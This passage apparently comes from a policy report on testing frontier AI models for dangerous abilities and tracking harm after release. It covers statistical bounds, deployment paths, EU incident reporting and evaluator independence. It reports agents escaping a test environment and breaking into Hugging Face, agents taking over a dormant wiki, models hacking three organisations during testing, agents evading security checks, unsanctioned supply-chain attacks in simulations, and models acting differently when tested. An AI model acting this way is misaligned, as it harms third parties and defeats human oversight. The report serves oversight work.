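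Elicitation largely consists of finding and removing such obstacles. Evaluators can check the set-up on tasks they know the model can do, read the records of failed attempts to see where it got stuck, and change the instructions, add a tool or allow more time. They should also vary how much computing power the model may use. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview did better with more computing power, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

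UK AISI publishes a graph showing the average number of steps each model completes on the network as it uses more tokens (small pieces of text). Readers can use such a graph to judge how complete a test was. If the line is still rising where the testers stopped, the model could probably have completed more steps. If the line flattened well before that point, more computing power alone is unlikely to change the result much.

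Refusals can also hide what a model can do, because a model that declines a hacking task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it. NIST explains that when CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with closed American models, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. The versions on sale have these safeguards on, so CAISI's scores describe what someone could do after getting around them, which is more than an ordinary customer could do. Evaluators can test this way only if the law or their agreement with the developer gives them a version without these safeguards.

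It is hard to know when to stop testing a model. Evaluators may have two weeks, while an attacker may spend months getting the model to work, so a test can understate what the attacker could do. But a result that took a team of specialists and a huge computing budget exaggerates what a lone criminal could do. The best solution is probably to report the effort along with the score, so that officials can decide which attackers could match that effort.

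### What a success and a failure support

Once evaluators have ruled out that the model exploited a mistake in the test or had seen the answer in its training data, a single success proves that it has the ability, no matter how many other attempts fail.

A model can be dangerous without a high success rate, because an attacker can try again. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on the network is 30 per cent and each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one takeover. But a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. After further tests in May, UK AISI cautioned that its evidence did not show "how these capabilities will perform against defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

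When a model fails a test, the result shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the access and time they had. A model that succeeds at a task once in ten attempts on average has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers who made only ten attempts might then report that it cannot do the task. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The UK government accepted in 2023 that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or establish that safeguards work.

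Some tests measure what a model tends to do without being asked. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. One attack proves that the model can do it, but officials will also want to know how often it would happen in normal work. That is harder to learn from a simulation, because the measured rate depends on how closely the simulated job resembles a real one.

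### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. This does not mean that its success rate is zero. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

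*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large

If testers see no successes in 300 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, they would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

An upper bound of one per cent still allows many successes if many people use the model. If they make ten million attempts a day, up to 100,000 could succeed.

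| Attempts, all failed | 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in ten million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3 per cent | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10,000 |

The testers would need about 30 million failed attempts to lower the bound to one success a day. That may be feasible for a short question that is scored automatically, but it isn't for a network attack that would take a person 20 hours.

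The bound does not predict how many dangerous attempts will succeed, because the true rate may be zero and most people who use a model are not trying to do anything dangerous. If one in 10,000 of the ten million daily uses were an attempt at the dangerous task, there would be 1,000 attempts a day, and the bound would allow ten successes. An official therefore needs an estimate of how many people will try, which the test cannot provide.

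The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a filter blocks all 300 attempts to get past it, up to 1 per cent of similar attempts might still succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that real use resembles the test. If testers make ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, a broken tool or a poor instruction could cause all 300 attempts to fail for the same reason. Attackers look for the weakest target, share methods that work, and repeat them, rather than choosing tasks at random from the testers' list. The success rate in real use could therefore be well above 1 per cent even though the calculation was correct.

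### When test scores and real use diverge

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model was scored on the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that its output met, and would need 100 per cent before Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

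The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models in that round fell short of the standard for employees too, even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch is one organisation with a small set of tasks, so the results might differ at a bank or a hospital. But Epoch's results show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

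In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do easy things every time. They gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

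The score of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, depends heavily on how testers count. It was right 69 per cent of the time on a single try. At least one of the 16 answers was right in 99 per cent of the groups, but all 16 were right in only 19 per cent. The 99 per cent figure would matter most in a test for dangerous abilities, because someone misusing a model may need only one success. The 19 per cent figure would matter more for a safeguard, which has to work every time.

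The study probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during preparation. Four people tried one question from each group, without tools, and were right 91 per cent of the time. The researchers did not ask them to answer each question 16 times, so the study does not show that people are more consistent than models.

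The study also shows why testers should be careful about assuming that errors are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70 per cent of the groups. It did so in 92 per cent, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. In a test for dangerous abilities, 300 attempts at a handful of tasks may likewise reveal much less than one attempt at each of 300 tasks.

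Two models with similar headline scores can also differ a lot in consistency. Fable 5.2 was about four points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 19 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. A short-staffed evaluation body that skips a new model because it scores about the same as one it has already tested could miss that the two behave quite differently in use.

Benchmarks seem to exaggerate how useful models are at work, but this doesn't mean that hacking tests exaggerate the danger to the same degree. They may overstate it somewhat, because a real network is messier than an imitation one. But an attack doesn't have to meet an employer's standards, such as Epoch's when it rejects a cluttered chart, and a clumsy break-in still does damage if it works.

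Small gains in consistency can also matter a lot in a long attack. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 97 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the attack 38 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 72 per cent. Real agents can often go back and try another way, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a model could become much more dangerous through an improvement that looks minor on a benchmark of single steps.

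### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the version tested, and developers keep changing their models. In May 2026 UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. It took over the 32-step network in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the leading models can do.

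The rise from three to six is weaker evidence than it looks. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because every earlier model had failed there. If a developer releases the newer version under the old name, the published result may no longer describe the model being sold.

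A model can also become more capable without further training if the developer lets it use more computing power for each answer. In the Google study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35 per cent of the groups at its low setting and in 68 per cent at its highest. Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed between settings, so evaluators cannot apply one correction to every model. They have to test at the highest setting customers will be able to use, and test again if the developer raises it.

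New tools can have a similar effect. A model that can only write text might describe an attack correctly but be unable to carry it out. Once a developer or customer connects it to a command line and a network, it can try the attack, read the error messages and correct itself. The customer may do this months after the test without telling anyone, and the model will not have changed.

Developers also adjust their safeguards, sometimes because customers complain that a model refuses harmless requests. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 1.9 per cent of its attempts at their simple questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 0.6 per cent. Customers benefit from fewer such refusals, but if a developer achieves this by loosening a filter, an evaluator who tested only the old filter does not know how well the new one stops dangerous requests. If a developer instead tightens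 its safeguards, earlier results may overstate the danger.

An evaluation report should list the exact model version, tools, computing limit and safeguards used, and the changes that would call for a new test. Running the full evaluation after every small update would be impractical, but repeating a short set of the most revealing tasks after each update could show when a full evaluation is worthwhile.

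### The case for testing before release

Despite these limits, governments test models before release mainly because people have often already been harmed by the time evidence emerges from real use. A properly contained test on a simulated network harms nobody, and the developer can still fix the model or withhold it. Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

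Tests also work well for showing that a model is dangerous, though a test that finds no danger does not guarantee that the model is safe. If a model completes a takeover in three of ten attempts, officials can act without knowing its exact success rate. In the founding paper, the UK government described evaluations as a possible "early warning system", which is a more modest and realistic aim than proving that a model is safe.

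Evaluators can also repeat a test. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and two versions of Mythos Preview on the same 32-step network, so readers can compare the models directly. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts. Real-world incidents are much harder to compare because the targets and attackers differ each time. Repeated tests also reveal trends. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A government can plan for such a trend even if each score is uncertain.

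A government body can also repeat a developer's own tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than its developer's technical report suggested. The developer may have used different tasks or settings, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean it was dishonest. But customers and officials with only the developer's figures would not have known about the difference.

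Repeating a test uses computing power, and UK AISI has released a tool called optstop to reduce the waste. It keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers should set such a rule in advance, because the usual margins of error no longer apply if they can stop whenever the score looks good.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. UK AISI's two simulated attacks are also becoming too easy. Once models succeed in ten of ten attempts, the institute will not be able to tell a strong model from a stronger one and will have to build harder simulations, which take longer to run. With only a few weeks before a release, evaluators may then have to choose between testing many abilities briefly and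 testing one or two well.

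## Finding out what happens after release

Once people start using a model, the developer, its customers and sometimes a victim who has never dealt with either hold the evidence of what it does. How much of that evidence a government body can see depends mainly on how the model is deployed.

### Six deployment paths and their records

| Path | Who holds the records | Whether the state can see them | What leaves no record |
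|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer has the conversations and account details | The Commission can ask for what it needs to check compliance; other authorities mostly need a court order or subpoena | What the user did with the answer |
| API | The developer has the requests and answers; the customer has everything its own software did with them | As above for the developer; no general power over the customer | Requests under contracts that forbid the developer to keep them |
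| Other firms' products and agents | The developer, the product's maker and the business using it each have a part | EU rules on keeping logs cover only high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The link between a request and an agent's action, if nobody kept both |
| Altered versions | Whoever altered the model or hosts it | Only if officials can find that person or firm | Usually the alteration itself |
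| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Only if officials can find that person or firm | Everything, if the user keeps no logs |
| Use inside the developer | The developer | Disputed in the EU; California receives summaries of risk assessments | Any run that nobody logged |

State prosecutors in the US can also use their general powers. After the Hugging Face incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These powers are useful once something has gone wrong and officials know whom to ask.

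Records are hardest to piece together when a firm other than the model's developer has built the product. Suppose a bank uses an agent that a software company built on a developer's model, and the agent deletes customer files. The developer has the requests the model received, the software company knows which tools the agent could use, and only the bank knows which files are missing. *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly points out that a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the business using the system still has to document what happened in its own.

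The AI Act will eventually require makers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep logs for at least six months. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) notes. Most chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk, so these duties will not cover them.

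### A simple model of harm

A short formula shows why the path matters so much. It is only an illustration, and nobody has reliable figures to put into it:

expected harm = the sum, over all paths, of (attempts × share that are harmful × success rate × damage per success)

"Attempts" here means every use of the model on that path. The table applies the formula to one model over one month, with invented numbers.

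| Path | Attempts | Harmful share | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 per cent | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Another firm's agent | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 per cent | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Downloaded weights | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30 per cent | €100,000 | €3 million |

In this example, people make 100 harmful attempts a month through the app and another 100 with the downloaded weights, but the expected harm from the weights is 150 times as large. The app's filters stop most attempts, and the developer soon suspends the attacker's account. People who have downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody interrupts them.

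A test before release estimates only the success rate, and usually for only one path. If officials tested the app and applied its 1 per cent success rate to all three paths, they would expect €130,000 of harm a month instead of €3.12 million. Evaluators can reduce this error by also testing a version without safeguards. Figures for the other three factors have to come from evidence about real use.

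The formula also works for accidents if "harmful" attempts include those in which an agent does something its user never asked for. But expected harm is an average, which makes it a poor guide to rare disasters. A path with a one in 10,000 chance of causing €10 billion of damage has an expected harm of €1 million. That is less than the table's figure for downloaded weights, but many governments would worry more about this path.

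### Evidence that the path changes the outcome

The best evidence comes from an experiment on political persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave a chatbot they had built to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. All the participants spent four weeks getting used to it, and the researchers then randomly divided them into three groups.

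For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, for eight weeks. It was to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The control group also used the unmodified chatbot but ended with a conversation about autumn.

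The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (95 per cent interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect may be zero. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034).

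One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Exposure cannot explain the whole difference, though, and a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Even if the entire covert effect came from that 60 per cent, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations per person, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

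Velez and colleagues conclude that typical laboratory tests of persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they resemble the open conversation. Their own study may also have overstated the covert chatbot's influence, since they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views.

The number of users still matters. If the 1-point estimate is right, covert argument in an app with 100 million users would change the position of a million people. Open conversations would have to reach almost five million people to change as many positions, and few people would agree to have one.

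A 2026 test of seven chatbots is weaker evidence about how the access path affects answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which used practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, including about one in three from Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface.

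If Anthropic is right, the same model gave worse answers through one interface than most voters would have received through another. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day would largely settle the disagreement, but it would not show how many people missed a vote because of a wrong answer, which is the outcome election officials care about.

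After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to analyse the attacker's commands, but leading commercial services blocked the requests because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran a downloadable model on its own servers, which completed the analysis, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). None of the data left Hugging Face, which was good for its security, but this also means that no developer has a record of the work. A criminal could use a downloadable model in the same way, without leaving the developer a record.

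### Incident reports under Article 55

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay" and describe possible remedies. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since made reporting mandatory too, for a shorter list of incidents.

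The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an AI system's failure must directly or indirectly lead to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "serious" leaves a developer a lot of room to decide that an incident does not count. If an agent escapes a test but does no measurable damage, the incident probably falls outside the definition, even though a regulator would want to know about it.

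The Code of Practice adds deadlines for developers that have signed it. They have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report.

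Developers may also fear that a report will look like a confession, so the Code states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025 takes the same position, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer can still expect questions, and a fine if the report shows that it broke another duty.

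Unlike the Act, the Code also mentions near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that near misses can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. But developers must promptly report only serious incidents, so the AI Office may not learn of a near miss until months later, from a revised document, unless it asks.

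An incident on a German wiki shows how uncertain incident reporting still is. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over the dormant site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, apparently to exchange tips about their tasks. Outside researchers discovered the activity. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman may have meant the company's report on Hugging Face, which would explain the contradiction. While press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident at all, the public has little chance of judging whether it did so on time.

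### What regulators knew about the Hugging Face incident

The dates of the Hugging Face incident are known in some detail, mostly from OpenAI itself:

- In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- Around 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents were active in Hugging Face's systems.
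- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an intrusion and informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.
- On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.
- On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, as Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported for Reuters.
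- On 26 August OpenAI published the technical report that revealed the warnings of May and June.

American law enforcement therefore seems to have been the first authority to hear of the incident, which the victim reported. The company responsible informed the Commission. Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post conflicts with the officials' account, though the officials have an interest in appearing well informed. Neither account suggests that any regulator discovered the incident on its own.

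It is less clear when OpenAI found out. According to a Reuters factbox on the website of the radio station WDEZ, OpenAI detected the activity only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. HSF Kramer's summary is similar. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but also that Hugging Face had begun containment by the time the two companies' teams spoke. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI's team found the activity on its own, but only after Hugging Face had contained it.

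The Code's deadline depends on when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement. If that was 16 July, the five days would have ended on 21 July, the day it publicly disclosed the incident. But if its staff should have recognised the danger in May, the more serious failure came well before any reporting deadline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. An official who had seen the May alert could have asked OpenAI to stop the test before anyone outside the company was harmed.

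OpenAI sent the AI Office a formal report on the break-in, according to Euractiv, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the duty probably did not apply, because the Act exempts research and testing.

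Two facts support Bastians and Herbosch. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) notes that how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test is unclear. Second, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than customers get, but it was still the same model. If the internal research model had been the only one involved, Küsters would have the better argument.

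The break-in also came through a path that is easy to overlook when planning tests. OpenAI's July statement cited a UK AISI evaluation showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long and complex cyber operations. The ability was therefore already known, and the missing information concerned what was happening inside OpenAI.

### What would have happened anyway

When an agent breaks into a company during a test and no human attacker is involved, the damage is fairly easy to attribute to the model. Harm from misuse is harder to attribute, because a criminal who used a model might have succeeded without it by working longer, hiring someone or using another model. The harm attributable to the model is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter directly.

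In an invented example, a country records 1,000 serious network attacks in the year before a model's release and 1,200 in the year after. If attacks had already been rising by 15 per cent a year, the country should have expected 1,150 without the model, which leaves 50 of the 200 extra attacks that the model might explain. But the model could also have caused more than 200 attacks if defenders had used it to prevent others.

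Logs can show that an attacker asked a model for help and received it, but they seldom show whether the attacker needed that help.

Users can also move between paths. The earlier table puts the expected harm from each harmful attempt at €200 through the app and €30,000 with downloaded weights. Blocking all 100 harmful users of the app would prevent €20,000 of expected harm. But if one of them switched to downloaded weights and did as well as the people already using them, total expected harm would rise. That person might lack the necessary skill, so this example overstates the effect, but a regulator that looks only at the app would miss the switch and count the block as a complete success.

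Medical researchers deal with the same difficulty by creating a comparison group. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent in the other group, with no more false alarms.

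A hospital that used the AI for everyone could not have learned this by counting the cancers found, because it would not have known how many two radiologists would have found. The researchers also had to wait to see which women developed symptoms between screenings. Cancers diagnosed in that period were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. So even a trial of 106,000 people, with a clear outcome that the medical system records, left an important question partly open.

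Officials cannot run a controlled trial of a model's effect on cyberattacks, because they would have to give the model to some criminals and withhold it from others. Serious misuse is also rare, victims often hide it, and developers may replace the model before the results are ready. Officials can sometimes find an approximate comparison group, such as a country that received the model later, but other differences between the countries may explain the result. For misuse, they will usually have to investigate individual cases and be open about how uncertain the total number of cases is.

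### Ways to learn more

#### Usage reports

A developer could regularly report how many requests its filters flagged as attempts at hacking or weapons work, how many accounts it closed, and how its customers use agents. These are totals, so they reveal little about any one person. Large developers already collect most of the data, so reporting them would take little extra work.

The totals are easy to misread, however. The app in the earlier table has 100 harmful attempts among 100 million uses. A filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless uses would flag 90 harmful attempts and about 100,000 harmless uses. Reporting all of these as "attempted attacks" would overstate the number of attacks about a thousandfold. A developer could also halve its figure by making its filter less sensitive.

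A regulator should therefore ask developers to have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged requests, and to report how often the filter was wrong. Human review costs more and requires someone to read private conversations, but a few thousand requests with the names removed would be enough for common kinds of misuse. If a kind of misuse occurs only once in a million uses, even a large sample of unflagged requests would probably contain no cases.

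Reports of this kind cover the app and most API use, but not the use of downloaded weights. Reports on internal use would need different categories, since the main worry there is what agents do without being asked.

#### Letting auditors read logs

Logs can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three told Anthropic they had not detected the activity. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without knowing it.

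Such cases are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If each of the three came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a tester who made 300 similar runs would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

Anthropic reviewed its own logs, with help from a security company. Outsiders have also read a developer's logs. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI over a total of only six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and that OpenAI redacted some information.

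That is at most 18 working days for about a week of activity. At the same rate, auditing a full year at one developer would take about 940 working days, or roughly four full-time staff. A regulator could afford that for a few developers, though the auditors would need scarce skills.

Privacy is the main objection to reading customers' logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and businesses paste in confidential contracts. If users believed officials were reading their conversations, some would stop asking for help and others would move to downloaded models, which nobody could monitor. Auditors could instead run approved searches on the developer's machines and take away only the counts. They would need a judge's permission to identify a user.

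A new body should start with logs of internal tests, because they contain few customer conversations, but it should not assume the logs are complete. METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web. An agent that can do that might also leave gaps in a log, and comparing the developer's records with the victim's would help find them.

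Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agents' traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publication would let many more people look for problems. It could also expose passwords and unrepaired security holes, so it would be safer to give the traces to a regulator first and publish them after the repairs.

#### Staged release

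A developer can release a model to a small group, watch what happens, and then offer it more widely, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. This limits the damage from an unexpected fault and needs no extra data about users, but it delays wider access and gives early users an advantage.

Staged release reveals common faults well but misuse poorly. If one use in a million is harmful, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the first 100,000 uses will include a harmful attempt. The real chance is probably lower, because developers choose early users they trust. Finding no misuse in the first month is therefore very little evidence of what criminals will do later.

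A developer could learn more from the delay by choosing at random which ordinary business customers receive the model first. Comparing them with the customers still waiting would show whether, for example, the new agent causes more data losses than the old one. This resembles the method of the Swedish trial and would require little more than an ordinary staged release. The comparison would not measure harm to people outside both groups, such as the victims of an attack.

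A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can stage the release through an API first, but not after publication.

#### Incident databases

Public databases record incidents reported in the press and other sources. They are cheap and raise few privacy concerns, because most of the information is already public. The best known belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which uses AI to summarise news reports.

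One incident can produce several entries in such a database, so counting entries does not give the number of incidents. The OECD's monitor has at least five entries that trace back to the Hugging Face incident, from OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) on 20 July to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) on 19 August. An official who plotted entries by month could mistake repeated press coverage of one attack for several attacks.

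The summaries can also be wrong about how serious an incident was. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), the models breached four other platforms. OpenAI's statement describes the use of four accounts on four services, but no compromise of the services themselves. OpenAI has a reason to play the incident down, but its statement is more specific, and an AI-written summary of a news story is hardly enough evidence to reject it.

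A database would be more useful if it gave each event a single number and recorded the deployment path, who discovered the incident, and when. The discovery details would show whether developers were getting better at noticing their own failures. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for underlying causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A good investigation takes far more work than a database entry, so it makes sense only for a few cases a year.

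Databases also depend on someone noticing an incident and making it public, but officials can look for some incidents themselves. Hennis notes that the Code lists software repositories, public forums and social media among the places a developer may monitor for patterns of use. A government team could watch the same places without anyone's permission, and could fairly easily have spotted eighteen thousand posts on a dormant wiki.

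Victims can also provide information independently of the developer. EU cybersecurity rules already require many organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Those reports go to cybersecurity authorities, and the victim may not know that a model was involved. If the authorities added a question about signs of automated attack and passed the answers to the AI Office, the Office could ask developers about an incident before they had decided whether to report it.

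## Judging whether a new evaluation body is independent

A government evaluation body needs independence from the companies it tests and from the ministers who oversee it. Companies can offer or withhold access, staff and money, while ministers can choose its head, cut its budget or stop it publishing. Resisting pressure from one can increase pressure from the other. For example, a body that refuses all help from companies depends more on the minister who funds it.

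Legal status is a poor guide to whether an evaluation body is independent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. It also cites two unnamed former officials who said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. UK AISI has no legal independence because it is part of a government department, but it has published findings that leading developers are unlikely to have welcomed.

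### Five questions

1. **Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them?** A fixed term and published grounds for dismissal protect a head who reports an unwelcome result.
2. **Where did the staff work before, and where do they go next?** An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it.
3. **Who pays?** Computing power, free use of models and office space count as well as money.
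4. **Who built the tests?** Whoever writes the tests decides which dangers they cover.
5. **Who controls access and publication?** It matters who can refuse a model, delete a passage or delay a report, and whether the body may tell the public that this happened.

| Question | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Chosen by the Commission | Chosen within government | Chosen by the Commerce Department; no permanent head since July 2026 |
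| Staff | EU staff, with outside experts for some tests | Government staff, some from leading developers | Government staff; one director came from Anthropic and left within days |
| Money | EU budget | About $80 million a year, mostly public | $10 million a year |
| Tests | Its own or its experts'; none published | Many of its own, including simulated networks | Its own, and some from companies such as Scale AI |
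| Access and publication | Access by law; the Commission controls publication | Access by consent; government controls publication | Access by consent; publication has stopped |

The British budget is an estimate from the Associated Press, which puts CAISI's at about one-eighth of it.

### The CAISI directorship

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Axios reported that Burns was pushed out after four days. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a vaguer account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), where an official thanked Burns, who was apparently still completing the formalities of joining, and said the department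 had decided to move in a different direction.

If the Post is right, the White House may have worried that a former employee would favour Anthropic. That would be a reasonable concern, though a rule keeping Burns out of decisions about former employers would have dealt with it. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. MeriTalk's summary mentions only Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI, so the legal fight seems the more likely reason. But the evidence is thin, and no official has publicly confirmed either explanation.

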